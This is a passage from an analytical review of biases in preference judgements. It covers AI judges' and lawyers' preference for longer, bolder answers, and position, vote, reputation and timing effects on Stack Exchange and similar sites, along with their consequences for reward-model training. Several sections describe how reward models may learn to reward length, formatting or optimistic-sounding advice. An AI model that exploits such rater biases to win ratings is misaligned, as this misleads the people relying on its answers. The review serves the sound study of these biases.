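| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically favors length and formatting more than people do. The table only weakly supports this, because the two sets contain different questions and answers. In another set, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Its preferred answers there were only 13% longer than the rejected ones, a smaller gap than in the human choices.

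*PRIMEAPE* offers a fairer comparison because its AI judges and human annotators assessed the same answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 percentage points more often than the annotators did, while the small model Phi-4-mini favoured them 2.0 points less often. When the annotators called a tie but an AI judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. If a human tie means the answers are roughly equal in quality, this figure is close to a direct measure of the AI judges' bias towards longer answers.

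Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of formatting in isolation. They removed one feature at a time from answers that had it, producing 200 pairs of otherwise identical answers per feature. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emoji 86.8% and the version with a list 75.8%. They ran this test only on AI judges and reward models, so it doesn't measure how strongly people would react to the same changes.

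Most of the evidence about people comes from votes, in which longer answers also tend to have more formatting. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which then ran Arena, found that Arena's rankings changed after adjustment for length and formatting. Arena describes length as the dominant factor in that analysis and formatting as secondary. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, also found that formatting mattered less than length.

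The French results seem to differ. When Zilinskas and colleagues put all their measures into one model, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 8% for length, about 7% for headings and 3% for emoji. Lists had no clear effect. The difference may come from the choice of measures. Length had the largest coefficient when the model included only length and formatting, but that coefficient shrank when the researchers added measures of language. One of these, the proportion of different words in an answer, falls automatically as answers get longer, so it accounts for some of length's apparent effect. Arena also measured length differences relative to the answers' lengths, while the French study used the raw difference.

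Formatting can only influence a choice if the answers differ in it, and how often they do varies with the subject. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for analysing preference data, answers differed in structured formatting in 71% of comparisons in its Arena data but only 20% in PRISM, which concentrates on questions about values. They differed in bold and italic text in 60% of the Arena comparisons and 2% of those in PRISM.

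Bold text can help a reader find the main point, so a preference for it need not be a mistake. However, one pattern in the French data suggests that bold text works partly through first impressions. It was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3% higher odds when they had continued the conversation. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that the people who continued may have had different needs. They also found that adjusting for formatting did not bring the site's rankings closer to the models' results on capability tests, though we might expect it to if formatting were only a distraction.

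### When the longer answer is the worse one

In a stronger test, the worse answer is the longer one. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short. This is worrying for accuracy, but it does not show that people reward padding, because an answer can be too short to be useful.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers chose between them. The lawyers preferred the answer intended to be better 67% of the time. But that answer was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so they could have been choosing by length.

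The researchers then kept the best answers and regenerated the weaker ones at greater length. If the best answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target for the new version was 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 choices between the best answers and these longer versions. On the same pairs, the best answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, we can separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. With equally long answers, the best answer would win 57% of the time, halfway between the two win rates. Quality therefore gives it a 7-point advantage over an even split, while length moves the win rate by about 13 points in either direction, nearly twice as much. In the formula from the previous section, these correspond to a quality gap of about 0.3 and a length effect of about 0.56.

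That assumption is doubtful because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the longer versions may contain more useful legal analysis. The model's instructions set a word target but did not limit the additions to padding. Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that AI judges favor longer answers because they contain more information, and the same could be true of lawyers. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 41 percentage points for the fall in win rate.

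The size of the length gap seemed to matter little to the lawyers. In the original comparisons, they chose the better answer 64% of the time when the gap was smallest (up to 337 words) and 66% when it was largest (962 words or more). Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers responded mainly to which answer was longer. If so, trimming a 2,000-word answer to 1,500 words would barely reduce its advantage over a 1,000-word answer.

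## Page position, visible votes and reputation

Length is a property of the answer itself, but sites also add cues around it. On Stack Exchange, each answer has a position on the page, a score beside it, and its author's reputation and badges underneath. Badges are bronze, silver or gold, with gold the rarest.

Page position, visible votes and reputation are hard to study separately because the site links them. Upvotes normally move an answer up the page, where more people read it and can vote for it. They also add to the author's reputation, which appears beside their later posts. The top answer therefore has the highest score, often has a well-known author, and may also be the best.

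### A page with invented scores

In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) removed these links by building an imitation Stack Exchange page. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and used data from 498 of them. Each worker read ten questions from a site for people learning English and picked "the most correct answer" to each from either two or eight answers. The researchers randomised the answer order separately for every worker.

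Of the workers, 270 saw no scores and the other 228 saw a score beside each answer. The instructions described the score as the number of people who had chosen that answer in the past, but the researchers had generated the scores at random. They arranged the scores in descending order down the page, as on the real site. Neither an answer's position nor its score was related to its quality.

| | Two answers | Eight answers |
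|---|---|---|
| No scores | The last answer won more often | The first few answers won more often |
| Invented scores, highest first | The first answer won 58% of choices | The top four answers won 68% of choices |

The result for two answers without scores is odd, and the researchers could not explain it. They give no percentage in the text, but they report a p-value below one in a million from 913 choices. A simple test against an even split would give that p-value only if the last answer won at least about 58% of the time.

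The median worker spent less than a minute per question, finishing all ten in 8 minutes without scores and 9.5 minutes with them, for 50 cents in total. Someone who needs the answer would probably read more of the page.

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman then tested whether an answer's score mattered. They held position fixed, in effect comparing workers who saw a top answer with 90 points to workers who saw one with 55. They found no significant relationship between an answer's score and its chance of winning, and concluded that perceived popularity is not a significant factor once position is accounted for.

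Showing the scores still probably affected which answers workers chose. Workers chose the first of two answers at most about 42% of the time without scores and 58% of the time with them, and the order was random in both groups. They seem to have ignored only how large the scores were. The researchers suggest that people who see scores in descending order trust the page to put better answers first. In early results from a follow-up that varied scores and positions independently, the scores had little effect, which fits this explanation.

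The test of score size was also weak for pages with eight answers. Scores ranged from 0 to 25, and the top answer always received the highest of the eight. If the researchers drew the scores evenly from that range, the top score would be 17 or more about 95% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the effect of a top answer with 3 votes differs from that of one with 300.

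Visible scores may affect choices partly by directing attention. Workers moved the mouse over lower answers about 5% less when scores were visible. But mouse movement is only a rough guide to what people read. In about 40% of choices among eight answers, the mouse had been over the chosen answer for almost no time.

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman also compared the workers with real voters on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. With two answers on the page, the voters chose the top one about as often as the workers did, even though the site's order presumably reflects quality to some extent. The researchers infer that position may influence votes more than quality does. But careful voters could favour the top answer because it is better, so the similar percentages don't show that voters and workers chose it for the same reason. With eight answers, the real voters preferred the top one more strongly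 than the workers did, as we would expect if quality also influenced their votes.

### The order of tied answers

A change to the real site provides better evidence about its voters. In August 2009, Stack Exchange stopped listing tied answers from oldest to newest and began showing them in random order. In a longer version of the paper, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) used this change as a natural experiment on Stack Overflow, with about 200,000 votes from before it and 2.8 million from after.

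The study examined pairs of tied answers on questions where the asker had not yet accepted an answer. Before the switch in how tied answers were ordered, the older answer in each pair always came first. Afterwards, it came first about half the time. Older answers may be better or worse than newer ones, but if that difference stayed the same across the switch, any fall in the older answer's share of votes must be due to position.

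An older answer was up to 30% more likely, in relative terms, to get the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. On pages with about 15 answers, its chance was roughly 45% when it came first and 35% under random order. Random order puts it first half the time and second the other half, so 35% must be the average of 45% and about 25%. Moving from second to first therefore nearly doubled its chance, from about 25% to 45%.

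The effect was smaller on pages with fewer answers. This agrees with the earlier regressions on 250 communities and with the experiment, in which the preference for the top half of the page was stronger with eight answers than with two.

The main weakness of this comparison is that Stack Overflow was growing quickly, so the voters before and after the switch were partly different people. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman checked this by using only votes from the six months on either side of the switch, and reached the same conclusions. They also had to reconstruct the order and number of answers each voter saw, with some error because the records give only the day of each vote.

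Oktay, Taylor and Jensen had studied the same switch in 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of position. According to Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, they apparently combined all the data, whatever the number of answers on the page. This can hide an effect in two ways. Most questions have only a few answers, so the pages where position matters least dominate the average. The mix of pages can also change over time, as in this invented example:

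| Answers on the page | Older answer's share, before | Older answer's share, after | Share of all votes, before | Share of all votes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 58% | 55% | 50% | 85% |
| Many | 46% | 36% | 50% | 15% |
| All pages together | 52% | 52% | 100% | 100% |

After the switch, the older answer does worse both on pages with few answers and on pages with many, but the overall figure does not change. This is because older answers do better on pages with few answers, and more of the later votes come from those pages. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman split their data by number of answers to avoid this problem, known as Simpson's paradox. It is unclear whether the mix of pages really shifted this way in 2009. Oktay and colleagues also had much less time to collect votes after the switch, which alone could have caused them to miss a modest effect.

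### Separating the cues with instrumental variables

Natural experiments like this one are rare, and this one covers only position. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) used instrumental variables, a method from economics, to estimate the effects of all three cues from ordinary site records. They applied it to Stack Exchange's English, Math and Super User sites, the last of which is for questions about computers.

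Economists have used the method to estimate how much education raises earnings. Comparing graduates with everyone else is misleading, because more able people may both study longer and earn more regardless of their schooling. So economists look for an instrument, something that changes how long people study but has no other connection to their earnings, such as growing up near a college. Suppose people who grew up near one have half a year more schooling on average and earn 4% more. If growing up nearby affects earnings only through schooling, half a year of schooling raises earnings by 4%, and a full year by about 8%.

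The method fails if the instrument affects the outcome by another route, or if something else affects both. For example, colleges may be in cities with higher wages. Researchers can use the data to check whether the instrument is related to schooling, but they can only argue that it has no other link to earnings.

To test whether reputation affects votes, Dev and colleagues used the popularity of the questions each user had answered in the past. An answer to a popular question gets more votes than an equally good answer to a less popular one, so some users have more reputation than others of the same ability. If these users also get more votes on their next answers, their reputation is a likely reason.

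By this method, an author's reputation score had only a small effect on votes, and ordinary regression gave a similar estimate. Gold badges had a larger effect, which ordinary regression understated by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. Their effect was about twice as large on the English site as on the Math site. Dev and colleagues suggest that judging answers about English is more subjective.

Ordinary regression understates the effect of badges, which is surprising. Able authors earn more badges and also write better answers, so badges should look more influential than they are. Measurement error is one possible explanation, because Dev and colleagues counted the badges each author had when posting, but later voters may have seen more. Errors of this kind usually shrink a regression estimate. A less favourable explanation is that some authors are good at choosing popular questions and writing for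 a wide audience, so their next answers would get more votes even if nobody looked at their badges. The researchers adjusted for the popularity of the current question, which deals with only part of this problem.

For early votes and position, the instruments were how soon an answer arrived after the question and whether it was the first, second or a later answer. An early arrival has more time to collect votes and move up the page. The researchers took each answer's score and position once its question had received the first 5% of its votes on answers, and estimated how these affected the remaining votes:

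| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instrumental variables | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Math | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

The estimated effect of early votes was about twice as large with ordinary regression as with instrumental variables. This makes sense, because good answers attract votes both early and late, and ordinary regression counts that whole association as an effect of the early votes. Ordinary regression understated the effect of position by almost half on the English site but hardly at all on the Math site.

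There are two reasons to be cautious about the position estimates. First, only questions with at least three answers have a third answer, and questions with more answers tend to be more popular. Answer position is therefore related to how many people visit and vote, and this part of the analysis does not adjust for popularity. Second, the direction of the effect is unclear. The paper's worked example numbers the top answer 1 and lower answers 2 and 3, so a positive coefficient would mean that lower answers gained more votes. Dev and colleagues interpret the positive coefficients as an advantage for higher answers. They may have reversed the scale, but they do not explain this.

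They also calculated position from votes alone, although at the time accepted answers normally appeared first whatever their score. The natural experiment is better evidence that position matters, because it compares tied answers on questions with no accepted answer.

### Whether people follow earlier votes

Dev and colleagues found that early votes still affected later ones after the correction, while the 2018 experiment found no effect of score size at a fixed position. The two results are compatible, partly because workers in the experiment had to choose one answer to every question, while voters on a real site can leave without voting. On a real site, a high score could therefore bring an answer more votes by drawing attention to it, without changing anyone's opinion of which answer is best.

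Randomised experiments on real sites support the idea that visible votes influence later ones. Muchnik et al., in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), randomly assigned artificial positive or negative ratings to comments on a news site and tracked the ratings that followed. MIT News reports that the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. The next person to see a comment with an artificial positive rating was 32% more likely to rate it positively than if the researchers had left it alone. These comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. This tendency to follow earlier voters is called herding.

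Negative ratings attracted some extra negative votes, but other users corrected them with positive ones, and the two roughly cancelled out. A single negative vote may therefore have a smaller lasting effect than a single positive vote, at least on that site.

The researchers also examined whether the ratings changed opinions or only changed who voted. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary of the study, co-author Taylor (2013) explains that the artificial ratings drew more people into voting. But the researchers found little evidence that the ratings attracted a more positive type of voter, and the share of positive votes changed within groups of users. Changed opinions therefore seem to account for at least part of the effect.

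Positive herding occurred in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those of economics, IT, "fun" or general news. IT is the closest of these subjects to Stack Overflow's, so the 25% figure may be too high for programming answers. However, the comparison may be limited because people discussing IT news are not usually choosing a solution to try.

Matthews, in *Use of credibility heuristics in a social question-answering service*, tested the cues on Stack Exchange answers. Fifty-three students rated how convincing they found answers on subjects related to their courses. About half saw the answers without the votes, the author's reputation or the asker's acceptance, and the rest saw these cues displayed prominently above the text. Showing the cues raised the correlation between the students' ratings and the answers' scores from 0.14 to 0.28.

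| Student's prior knowledge of the topic | Correlation with score, cues hidden | Correlation with score, cues shown |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| High | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Students who knew little about a topic barely agreed with the site's voters when they couldn't see the cues. When they could, they agreed with the voters almost as much as knowledgeable students did, and they rated answers more confidently. In 532 usable comments explaining their ratings, students mentioned the score or the author's reputation only three times. People who follow votes may not notice that they do, or may not want to admit it, so asking labellers for their reasons is a poor way to find this bias.

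The study can't show which of the three cues influenced the students' ratings, because Matthews showed or hid them together. It also doesn't show that the students judged worse with the cues. A beginner who trusts 50 voters over a first impression may well end up with a better answer. The problem is counting the beginner's rating as a separate judgement. If ten people vote for an answer because it already has five votes, its score rises to 15, but we learn little more about its quality.

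The 2018 experiment's finding about score size does not rule out herding, and its comparison of pages with and without scores suggests that visible scores matter. Dev and colleagues report that Hogg and Lerman (2015) put the effect of social signals on popularity at about half that of position or content. The most plausible reading is that visible votes have a real but moderate effect, and that on many sites votes have more influence through the order of the page than through the displayed scores.

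### After the asker accepts an answer

The check mark is another visible vote. Burghardt and colleagues found in their regressions that voters' support for an answer rose after the asker accepted it, usually by more on pages with more answers. Voters already favoured the answer before then, but acceptance doesn't change its text, so the researchers conclude that voters treat the check mark as a sign of quality.

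They also offer a rival explanation, the "lazy voter" hypothesis, that late voters may put in less effort and rely more on cues of every kind. Earlier research had found that people who *answer* early on Stack Overflow have higher reputations than people who answer late, so voters might differ in the same way. But in the regressions, the age of an answer had little influence on votes, while the number of answers had a lot. This suggests the hypothesis is wrong, though the age of an answer does not directly measure how careful its voters are.

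Authors can also edit their answers after acceptance, so some accepted answers may have improved. More importantly, acceptance moved the answer to the top of the page. The regressions included page position, but an accepted answer was normally in first place, so it is hard to separate the effect of the acceptance mark from the effect of position.

In September 2021, Stack Overflow separated the accepted mark from page position when it stopped pinning accepted answers to the top and began sorting them by score like any other answer. Users had been requesting this since 2013, according to the announcement on Meta Stack Exchange. If voters now favour an answer after acceptance as strongly as they did before the change, the mark must be responsible. If the increase has mostly disappeared, it was caused by the answer's position.

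Other sites on the network could serve as a comparison group. One list on the announcement page shows 28 sites that wanted to drop the pin, including Math and Physics, and 10 that wanted to keep it, including Super User and Code Review. Because each site chose whether to keep the pin, the two groups may differ in other ways. A commenter complained that about 30 people were deciding for sites with tens of thousands of users. Still, comparing how voting changed on these two groups would be more informative than comparing early and late voters on one site.

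Users who debated the change disagreed about how much weight acceptance should carry. One popular proposal was to use it only to break ties, placing an accepted answer above others with the same score. An opponent objected, much as Baker had, to giving askers an extra vote. Tie-breaking would bring back some of the old problem, since the natural experiment shows that being even one place higher on the page can attract votes.

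### Order and votes in AI labels

Order effects can occur in AI preference labels too, because every comparison has to put one answer first or on the left. In the most similar condition of the 2018 experiment, which showed two answers and no scores, workers chose the second answer more often, so labellers do not necessarily favour the first. The direction could easily change with longer answers, a side-by-side layout or more careful labellers. The task was also different, since the workers were choosing among human answers to short questions about English.

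Answer order does the most damage when it correlates with another difference between the answers. Suppose a labelling tool always puts the new model's answer second, and labellers pick the second of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the new model's answers about 0.2 extra points. A reward model's input normally includes the text of the answers but not their positions on the screen, so it can only fit those points to differences in the text. If the new model uses more bullet points, the reward model may learn to score bullet points higher. If the order were randomised, the same preference for second place would mostly add random error.

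Judging by the experiment and the natural experiment, labellers who rank four or eight answers at once may be more affected than those who compare two. But a labeller paid to read every answer differs from a site visitor, who can stop at the first useful one.

Visible votes should matter much less, since labellers rarely see any. A first labeller's decision could have a similar effect, though, if a second labeller sees it before checking the same pair. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it appears, just as a long run of upvotes is on a site.

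The main exception is labels from forums. A developer can turn Stack Exchange records into preference labels by marking the higher-scoring of two answers as preferred. These labels carry over the effects of page order, early votes, the author's badges and the check mark, none of which appear in the text that the model trains on. Like other binary labels, they also omit how close the scores were. If two equally good answers finish with 12 and 10 votes because one received a lucky early upvote, the training data show only that the first was preferred.

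Labellers usually judge answers without seeing the models' names, but a model's reputation could still bias them because they may recognise its style. Most participants in the study by Kabir and colleagues recognised ChatGPT this way. A labeller who recognises a model and thinks highly of it could favour its answers, much as a voter might favour an author with gold badges.

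## When answers arrive and when they are judged

An early answer has more time to collect votes and move up the page. It may also satisfy the asker, who then stops looking. People often judge an answer before trying it, so they may reward one that sounds right but doesn't work.

Head starts and early stopping can occur only when answers arrive one after another. Labellers can judge answers before trying them even when the answers arrive together, so of the three, this matters most for AI preference labels, where the labeller usually gets both answers at once.

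### The head start

Suppose a question gets 100 visitors on its first day and 10 a day after that, and one visitor in 20 upvotes any good answer they see. Answer A is there from the start, and an equally good answer B arrives a day later. After ten days, 190 people have seen A and 90 have seen B, so A has about 9.5 votes on average and B has 4.5. After a year, A has 187 and B has 182. A still leads by five votes, but that lead is now small compared with the totals.

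On a real site the advantage can last much longer, because early votes also move A up the page and most questions lack the steady stream of later voters in this example. *Knowledge fixation and accretion* (2014), an analysis of Stack Overflow's records up to 2011, found that most voting happens within a few days of the question. If voting in the example stopped after ten days, A would keep its two-to-one lead permanently.

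Stack Overflow's users know that fast answers have an advantage, which they call the "fastest gun" problem. One described watching the page of newest questions as the easiest way to earn reputation. Earlier research cited in *Knowledge fixation and accretion* put the median time to an answer on the site at 11 minutes. Across 250 Stack Exchange communities, Burghardt and colleagues found a median of 2.77 hours to the first answer and 4.47 hours to the one the asker eventually accepted. A few minutes' delay may therefore put an author at a much greater disadvantage on Stack Overflow than on a quieter site.

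### Whether early answers are better

Favouring early answers would be reasonable if the people who know most also reply fastest. This may be true on Stack Overflow. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2012) found in *Discovering Value From Community Activity On Focused Question Answering Sites* that early answers there tend to come from users with higher reputations.

Yahoo! Answers did not show the same pattern. Chua and Banerjee, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Answers in Yahoo! Answers*, posted 600 questions there, collected 1,459 answers, and split the answerers at the median number of points. Both halves took 369 minutes on average to answer. The high scorers were quicker with opinion questions and questions in several parts, and the low scorers were quicker with facts, lists and definitions. The points system may explain part of the difference between the sites. Yahoo! gave points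 for posting any answer, so a high total could reflect persistence more than knowledge.

An author's reputation is only a rough guide to the quality of an answer, so it is better to rate the answers directly. Chua and Banerjee, in *So Fast so Good*, posted 3,000 questions across six English and Chinese sites, and three trained coders rated the 5,356 answers from 1 to 5. Quality and speed had no significant correlation for any type of question except definitions, where the correlation was only −0.09.

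They also compared the best answer to each question with the fastest, using the 728 questions that drew at least three answers. The best answers scored 4.09 and took 693 minutes on average, while the fastest scored 3.85 and took 388 minutes. By definition, the fastest answer can't arrive later than the best answer or score higher than it, so the comparison would show this apparent trade-off between speed and quality even if none existed.

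Rated quality rose with each new answer on 17.0% of these questions (about 124) and fell with each new answer on 10.4% (about 76). If quality were unrelated to order, rises and falls should be about equally common. Later answers therefore seem slightly better on average, although quality followed no clear pattern on 45% of the questions.

One example shows why a better answer may not be worth the wait. Someone asked how many championships the basketball player Kobe Bryant had won. Within an hour people had replied "5 championships" and "5 rings", which was enough for an asker who only wanted the number. More than three hours later, another user listed all five seasons, and the coders rated that answer best.

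### Why studies of arrival disagree

Several studies examined whether askers favour early answers. Burghardt and colleagues summarise two on Yahoo! Answers, by Rechavi and Rafaeli (2011) and by Shah (2011), as well as the one by Anderson and colleagues. More recently, Jang and Kim (2024), in *Key traits of top answerers on Korean Social Q&A platforms*, studied 903 leading answerers on Naver Knowledge-iN, a large South Korean site. The findings seem to conflict:

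| Study | Site | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Askers tend to favour the first answer |
| Rechavi and Rafaeli | Yahoo! Answers | Askers take response time into account |
| Shah | Yahoo! Answers | First answers did best among the first five, but sixth answers did better still |
| *Knowledge fixation and accretion* | Stack Overflow | Askers accepted 65% of first answers and 20% of fourth answers |
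| Burghardt and colleagues | 250 Stack Exchange communities | Order of arrival had little effect after adjustment for other features |
| Jang and Kim | Naver Knowledge-iN | Response time did not predict how often askers chose an answerer |

Much of the fall from 65% to 20% could come from the number of competing answers. A first answer may be the only one, while a fourth always competes with at least three others. Suppose a site has equal numbers of questions with one, two, three and four answers, and every asker accepts one at random. Askers would then accept 52% of first answers and 25% of fourth answers, even though order did not affect their choices. The Stack Overflow figures are not adjusted for this, and Burghardt and colleagues report that 42% of the questions in their data received a single answer.

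The sites' rules also affect which answers appear to be preferred. On Stack Overflow, answers can arrive after the asker has accepted one. These late answers count as losers even if the asker never reads them, which makes early answers look more popular. On Yahoo! Answers, choosing a best answer closed the question. An asker who waited for a satisfactory answer would often choose a recent one, which may help explain why sixth answers did well in Shah's study.

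The regressions by Burghardt and colleagues measure only the effect of answer order that remains after adjusting for an answer's score and its position on the page. Those are two of the main ways a head start helps. Before August 2009, even when scores were tied, the older answer appeared first. Early answers could therefore have a large overall advantage even though the regressions found little effect of order. After the adjustments, askers slightly preferred newer answers, while people who voted before an answer was accepted slightly preferred older ones.

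An answer's response time and its order of arrival are different measures. In *Knowledge fixation and accretion*, order of arrival predicted acceptance better than length did, while the time since the question predicted it no better than chance. An answer that takes an hour might be the first on an obscure subject and the tenth on a popular one, so pooling response times across subjects hides any effect of order. Jang and Kim averaged response times over each person's answers, which has the same problem. They also studied only top answerers, whose answers askers chose 85% of the time on average, so there was little variation for speed to explain.

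None of these studies isolates a preference for early answers. To do so, a researcher would have to show askers the same answers at the same time and vary only the posting times displayed beside them.

### Settling for a good-enough answer

Askers may choose an early answer because it is good enough and they would rather get on with their task than wait. Psychologists call this satisficing. It need not be a mistake. Aperjis, Huberman and Wu (2010), in *Human Speed-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Search*, give the example of a Yahoo! Answers user who asked which graphics card to buy. A slightly better recommendation may not be worth several more days without the card.

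They modelled the decision by comparing the value of one more answer with the expected cost of waiting for it. If u(n) is the value of having n answers, and c(T) is the cost of waiting a time T for the next one, the asker should stop when

u(n + 1) − u(n) < E[c(T)]

where E means the average over the times the asker thinks the wait could take. A second answer may correct the first, but a twentieth probably repeats the other nineteen. If so, the left side shrinks as answers accumulate, and askers should become less patient.

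The data fit this prediction. Aperjis and colleagues examined 1,536 questions that askers had closed within 100 hours by choosing a best answer. Of these, 29% closed within a day, although the site allowed four days. Askers with more answers tended to wait less time after the latest one before choosing (correlation −0.15). In a regression that assumed askers checked the page every hour, ten extra answers raised the odds of closing the question at a given check by about 31%.

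This is weaker evidence of impatience than it seems. When answers arrive quickly, the latest one is usually recent no matter when the asker closes the question, which produces a negative correlation by itself. The regression controls for the pace of answers, but not for how long the question has been open. Every question in the sample closed within 100 hours, so the chance of closing had to rise as that limit approached, and questions that have been open longer also tend to have more answers.

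Their second model concerns quality. The asker keeps waiting while the latest answer is valuable enough, and closes the question when the value falls below a threshold. This differs from satisficing, in which the asker stops when an answer is good enough. Questions received 6.1 answers on average, and the model correctly predicted how the number varied between questions. But the predicted curve describes how long a randomly varying quantity takes to drift to a threshold, and it has the same shape whether the threshold is above or below the starting point. We therefore cannot infer from the good fit whether askers stopped because they were satisfied or because they were disappointed.

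Laboratory evidence is also mixed. Aperjis and colleagues cite experiments in which people choose from a series of candidates. People tend to stop too early when they cannot return to a candidate they have passed over, and to search for too long when they can return but each further look costs something. Askers are closer to the second situation because earlier answers stay on the page.

An asker who satisfices by accepting the second answer has judged it good enough to stop waiting for others, and perhaps better than the first. They have expressed no opinion of a third answer that arrives the next day. If a developer later creates preference labels by pairing the accepted answer with every other answer on the page, some labels will record comparisons the asker never made.

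Chatbot logs can have the same problem. A user who asks for a second version of an answer and keeps it has compared two answers, but one who stops after the first has compared it only with their own idea of what is good enough. A labeller who is shown two answers together doesn't have to wait for the second, but can still stop reading once the first seems fine.

### Choosing before checking

Few askers in one interview study checked an answer after first judging it, though a later check could lead them to reconsider a hasty choice. Kim (2010), in *Questioners' credibility judgments of answers in a social question and answer site*, interviewed 36 people about questions they had recently asked on Yahoo! Answers. Twelve said they had verified an answer against another source. Ten did so while first deciding whether to believe it, and only two did so later, when they began to doubt the information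 while using it.

People checked facts more than opinions. Ten of the 23 who wanted information had verified an answer, compared with two of the 13 who wanted a conversation. Of these twelve, five only followed a link in the answer. The other seven did more work. One man who was considering a new kind of cat litter box, for example, looked up the manufacturer's page and several review sites. Reasons for not checking included lack of time, familiarity with the subject, and having already tried every other source.

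Some askers had not read all the answers carefully. When a question drew many answers, they concentrated on the few that caught their attention at first glance. Four people did not assess credibility at all, in some cases because they had only wanted sympathy or a joke.

These figures probably overstate how much askers check. Kim warns that people may claim to verify more than they do, and most of the interviewees were frequent users who already knew the subject. But the interviews may also have missed some later checks, because Kim usually invited people within a day of their posting a question, and some may not have used the answer yet. A better study would ask the same people again after a month whether the answer had worked.

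Checking a website also doesn't show whether a solution will work for the asker. The man with the cat could confirm that the litter box existed and that reviewers liked it, but not that his cat would use it.

### Accepted answers that go out of date

An asker can choose the best answer available and have a better one arrive later. *Knowledge fixation and accretion* describes a programmer who asked about iPhone software and accepted a very brief answer. Almost a year later, someone posted a fuller answer with a code example. Voters preferred it, and it quickly rose above two of the older answers.

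Of about 1.8 million questions in the data, 90% received no answers after the first 30 days. Among the roughly 185,000 that received late answers, those answers outscored the early ones about 13% of the time. This figure is a poor estimate of how often a late answer is better, because late answers have fewer voters and start lower on the page. People may also hold back good late answers. In a survey cited in the same study, some Yahoo! Answers users said they did not answer questions that already had replies because they feared nobody would notice theirs.

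Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues found that some Stack Overflow answers were already obsolete when they were posted, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's 2022 summary of their research, *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*. The researchers point out that software could detect many obsolete answers while they are still being typed. An asker makes a mistake by accepting an answer that is already obsolete, but not by accepting one that becomes obsolete five years later. The mistake may go unnoticed, since outdated code may still run.

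The acceptance mark looks the same in both cases. A preference label has the same limitation if the developer discards its date. Suppose a labeller in 2023 correctly preferred an answer that recommended the then-current version of a programming tool. A reward model trained on that label in 2026 may learn to favour the old version, even though the labeller was not biased.

### Rating AI answers in hindsight

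Most preference labels record a labeller's prediction, made on first reading, of which answer would be more useful. If the labeller can check both answers on the spot, as with simple arithmetic, the delay between reading and using them hardly matters. With advice about what to buy or how to treat an injury, the labeller may never learn whether it worked.

Suppose a user needs a printer that works with an old computer. Answer A recommends a cheap model without mentioning that it does not work with the computer. Answer B recommends a more expensive model that does. Suppose also that 70% of people prefer A when they read the answers, but only 10% prefer it after trying to connect the printer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A goes from 0.85 points ahead of B to 2.2 points behind. Collecting more labels from people who have only read the answers would not help, because they would all lack the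 same information.

Liang et al. (2025), in *RLHS* (short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tried to supply that information before the rating. They argue that immediate ratings depend on people's predictions of the outcome, and that an answer can earn a good rating by making those predictions too optimistic. In their method, an AI model simulates a plausible outcome of following the advice, and the evaluator sees that outcome before rating the answer. They tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In a study with human users, people were more satisfied and better able to achieve their goals with a model trained on hindsight ratings than with one trained on immediate ratings.

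The higher satisfaction suggests that advice shaped by hindsight ratings can be useful without being unpleasant. However, a simulation can only reveal problems that the model predicts. The Stack Overflow code that removes an error by switching off a security check would look better after a simulation in which the program runs without the error. Real experience might also make it look better, since most users of the code will never notice an attack.

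Ratings collected after real use have another gap, because someone who chooses answer A usually tries only A. If the printer fails, they learn that A was bad, but not whether B would have worked. A simulation can show an outcome for both answers. To get the same comparison from real use, a developer would have to give A to some users and B to others at random, then ask both groups later how it went.

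## Agreement with the asker and emotional support

Someone who asks whether they were right to miss a sister's wedding can't test the answers the way a buyer can test a recommended printer, and they may have a preferred answer in mind before asking. A reply might agree with the asker ("You were right not to go") or offer emotional support without agreeing ("That sounds miserable, but I think you owe her a call"). The asker may also notice when answerers agree with each other, for example if six out of seven tell them to apologise.

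Agreement with the asker's opinion is the most likely of these to cause bias, because repeating an opinion does not make it more likely to be right. If the asker came for emotional support, it is part of the answer's quality. Agreement among answerers, like a run of upvotes, is weaker evidence if later people copied earlier ones. Two of the 36 Yahoo! Answers users Kim interviewed relied on other users' ratings of an answer because they thought a group could judge better than its smartest member. AI labellers have less of this evidence, since they usually compare only two answers. If one model wrote both, the answers may agree because the model made the same mistake in both.

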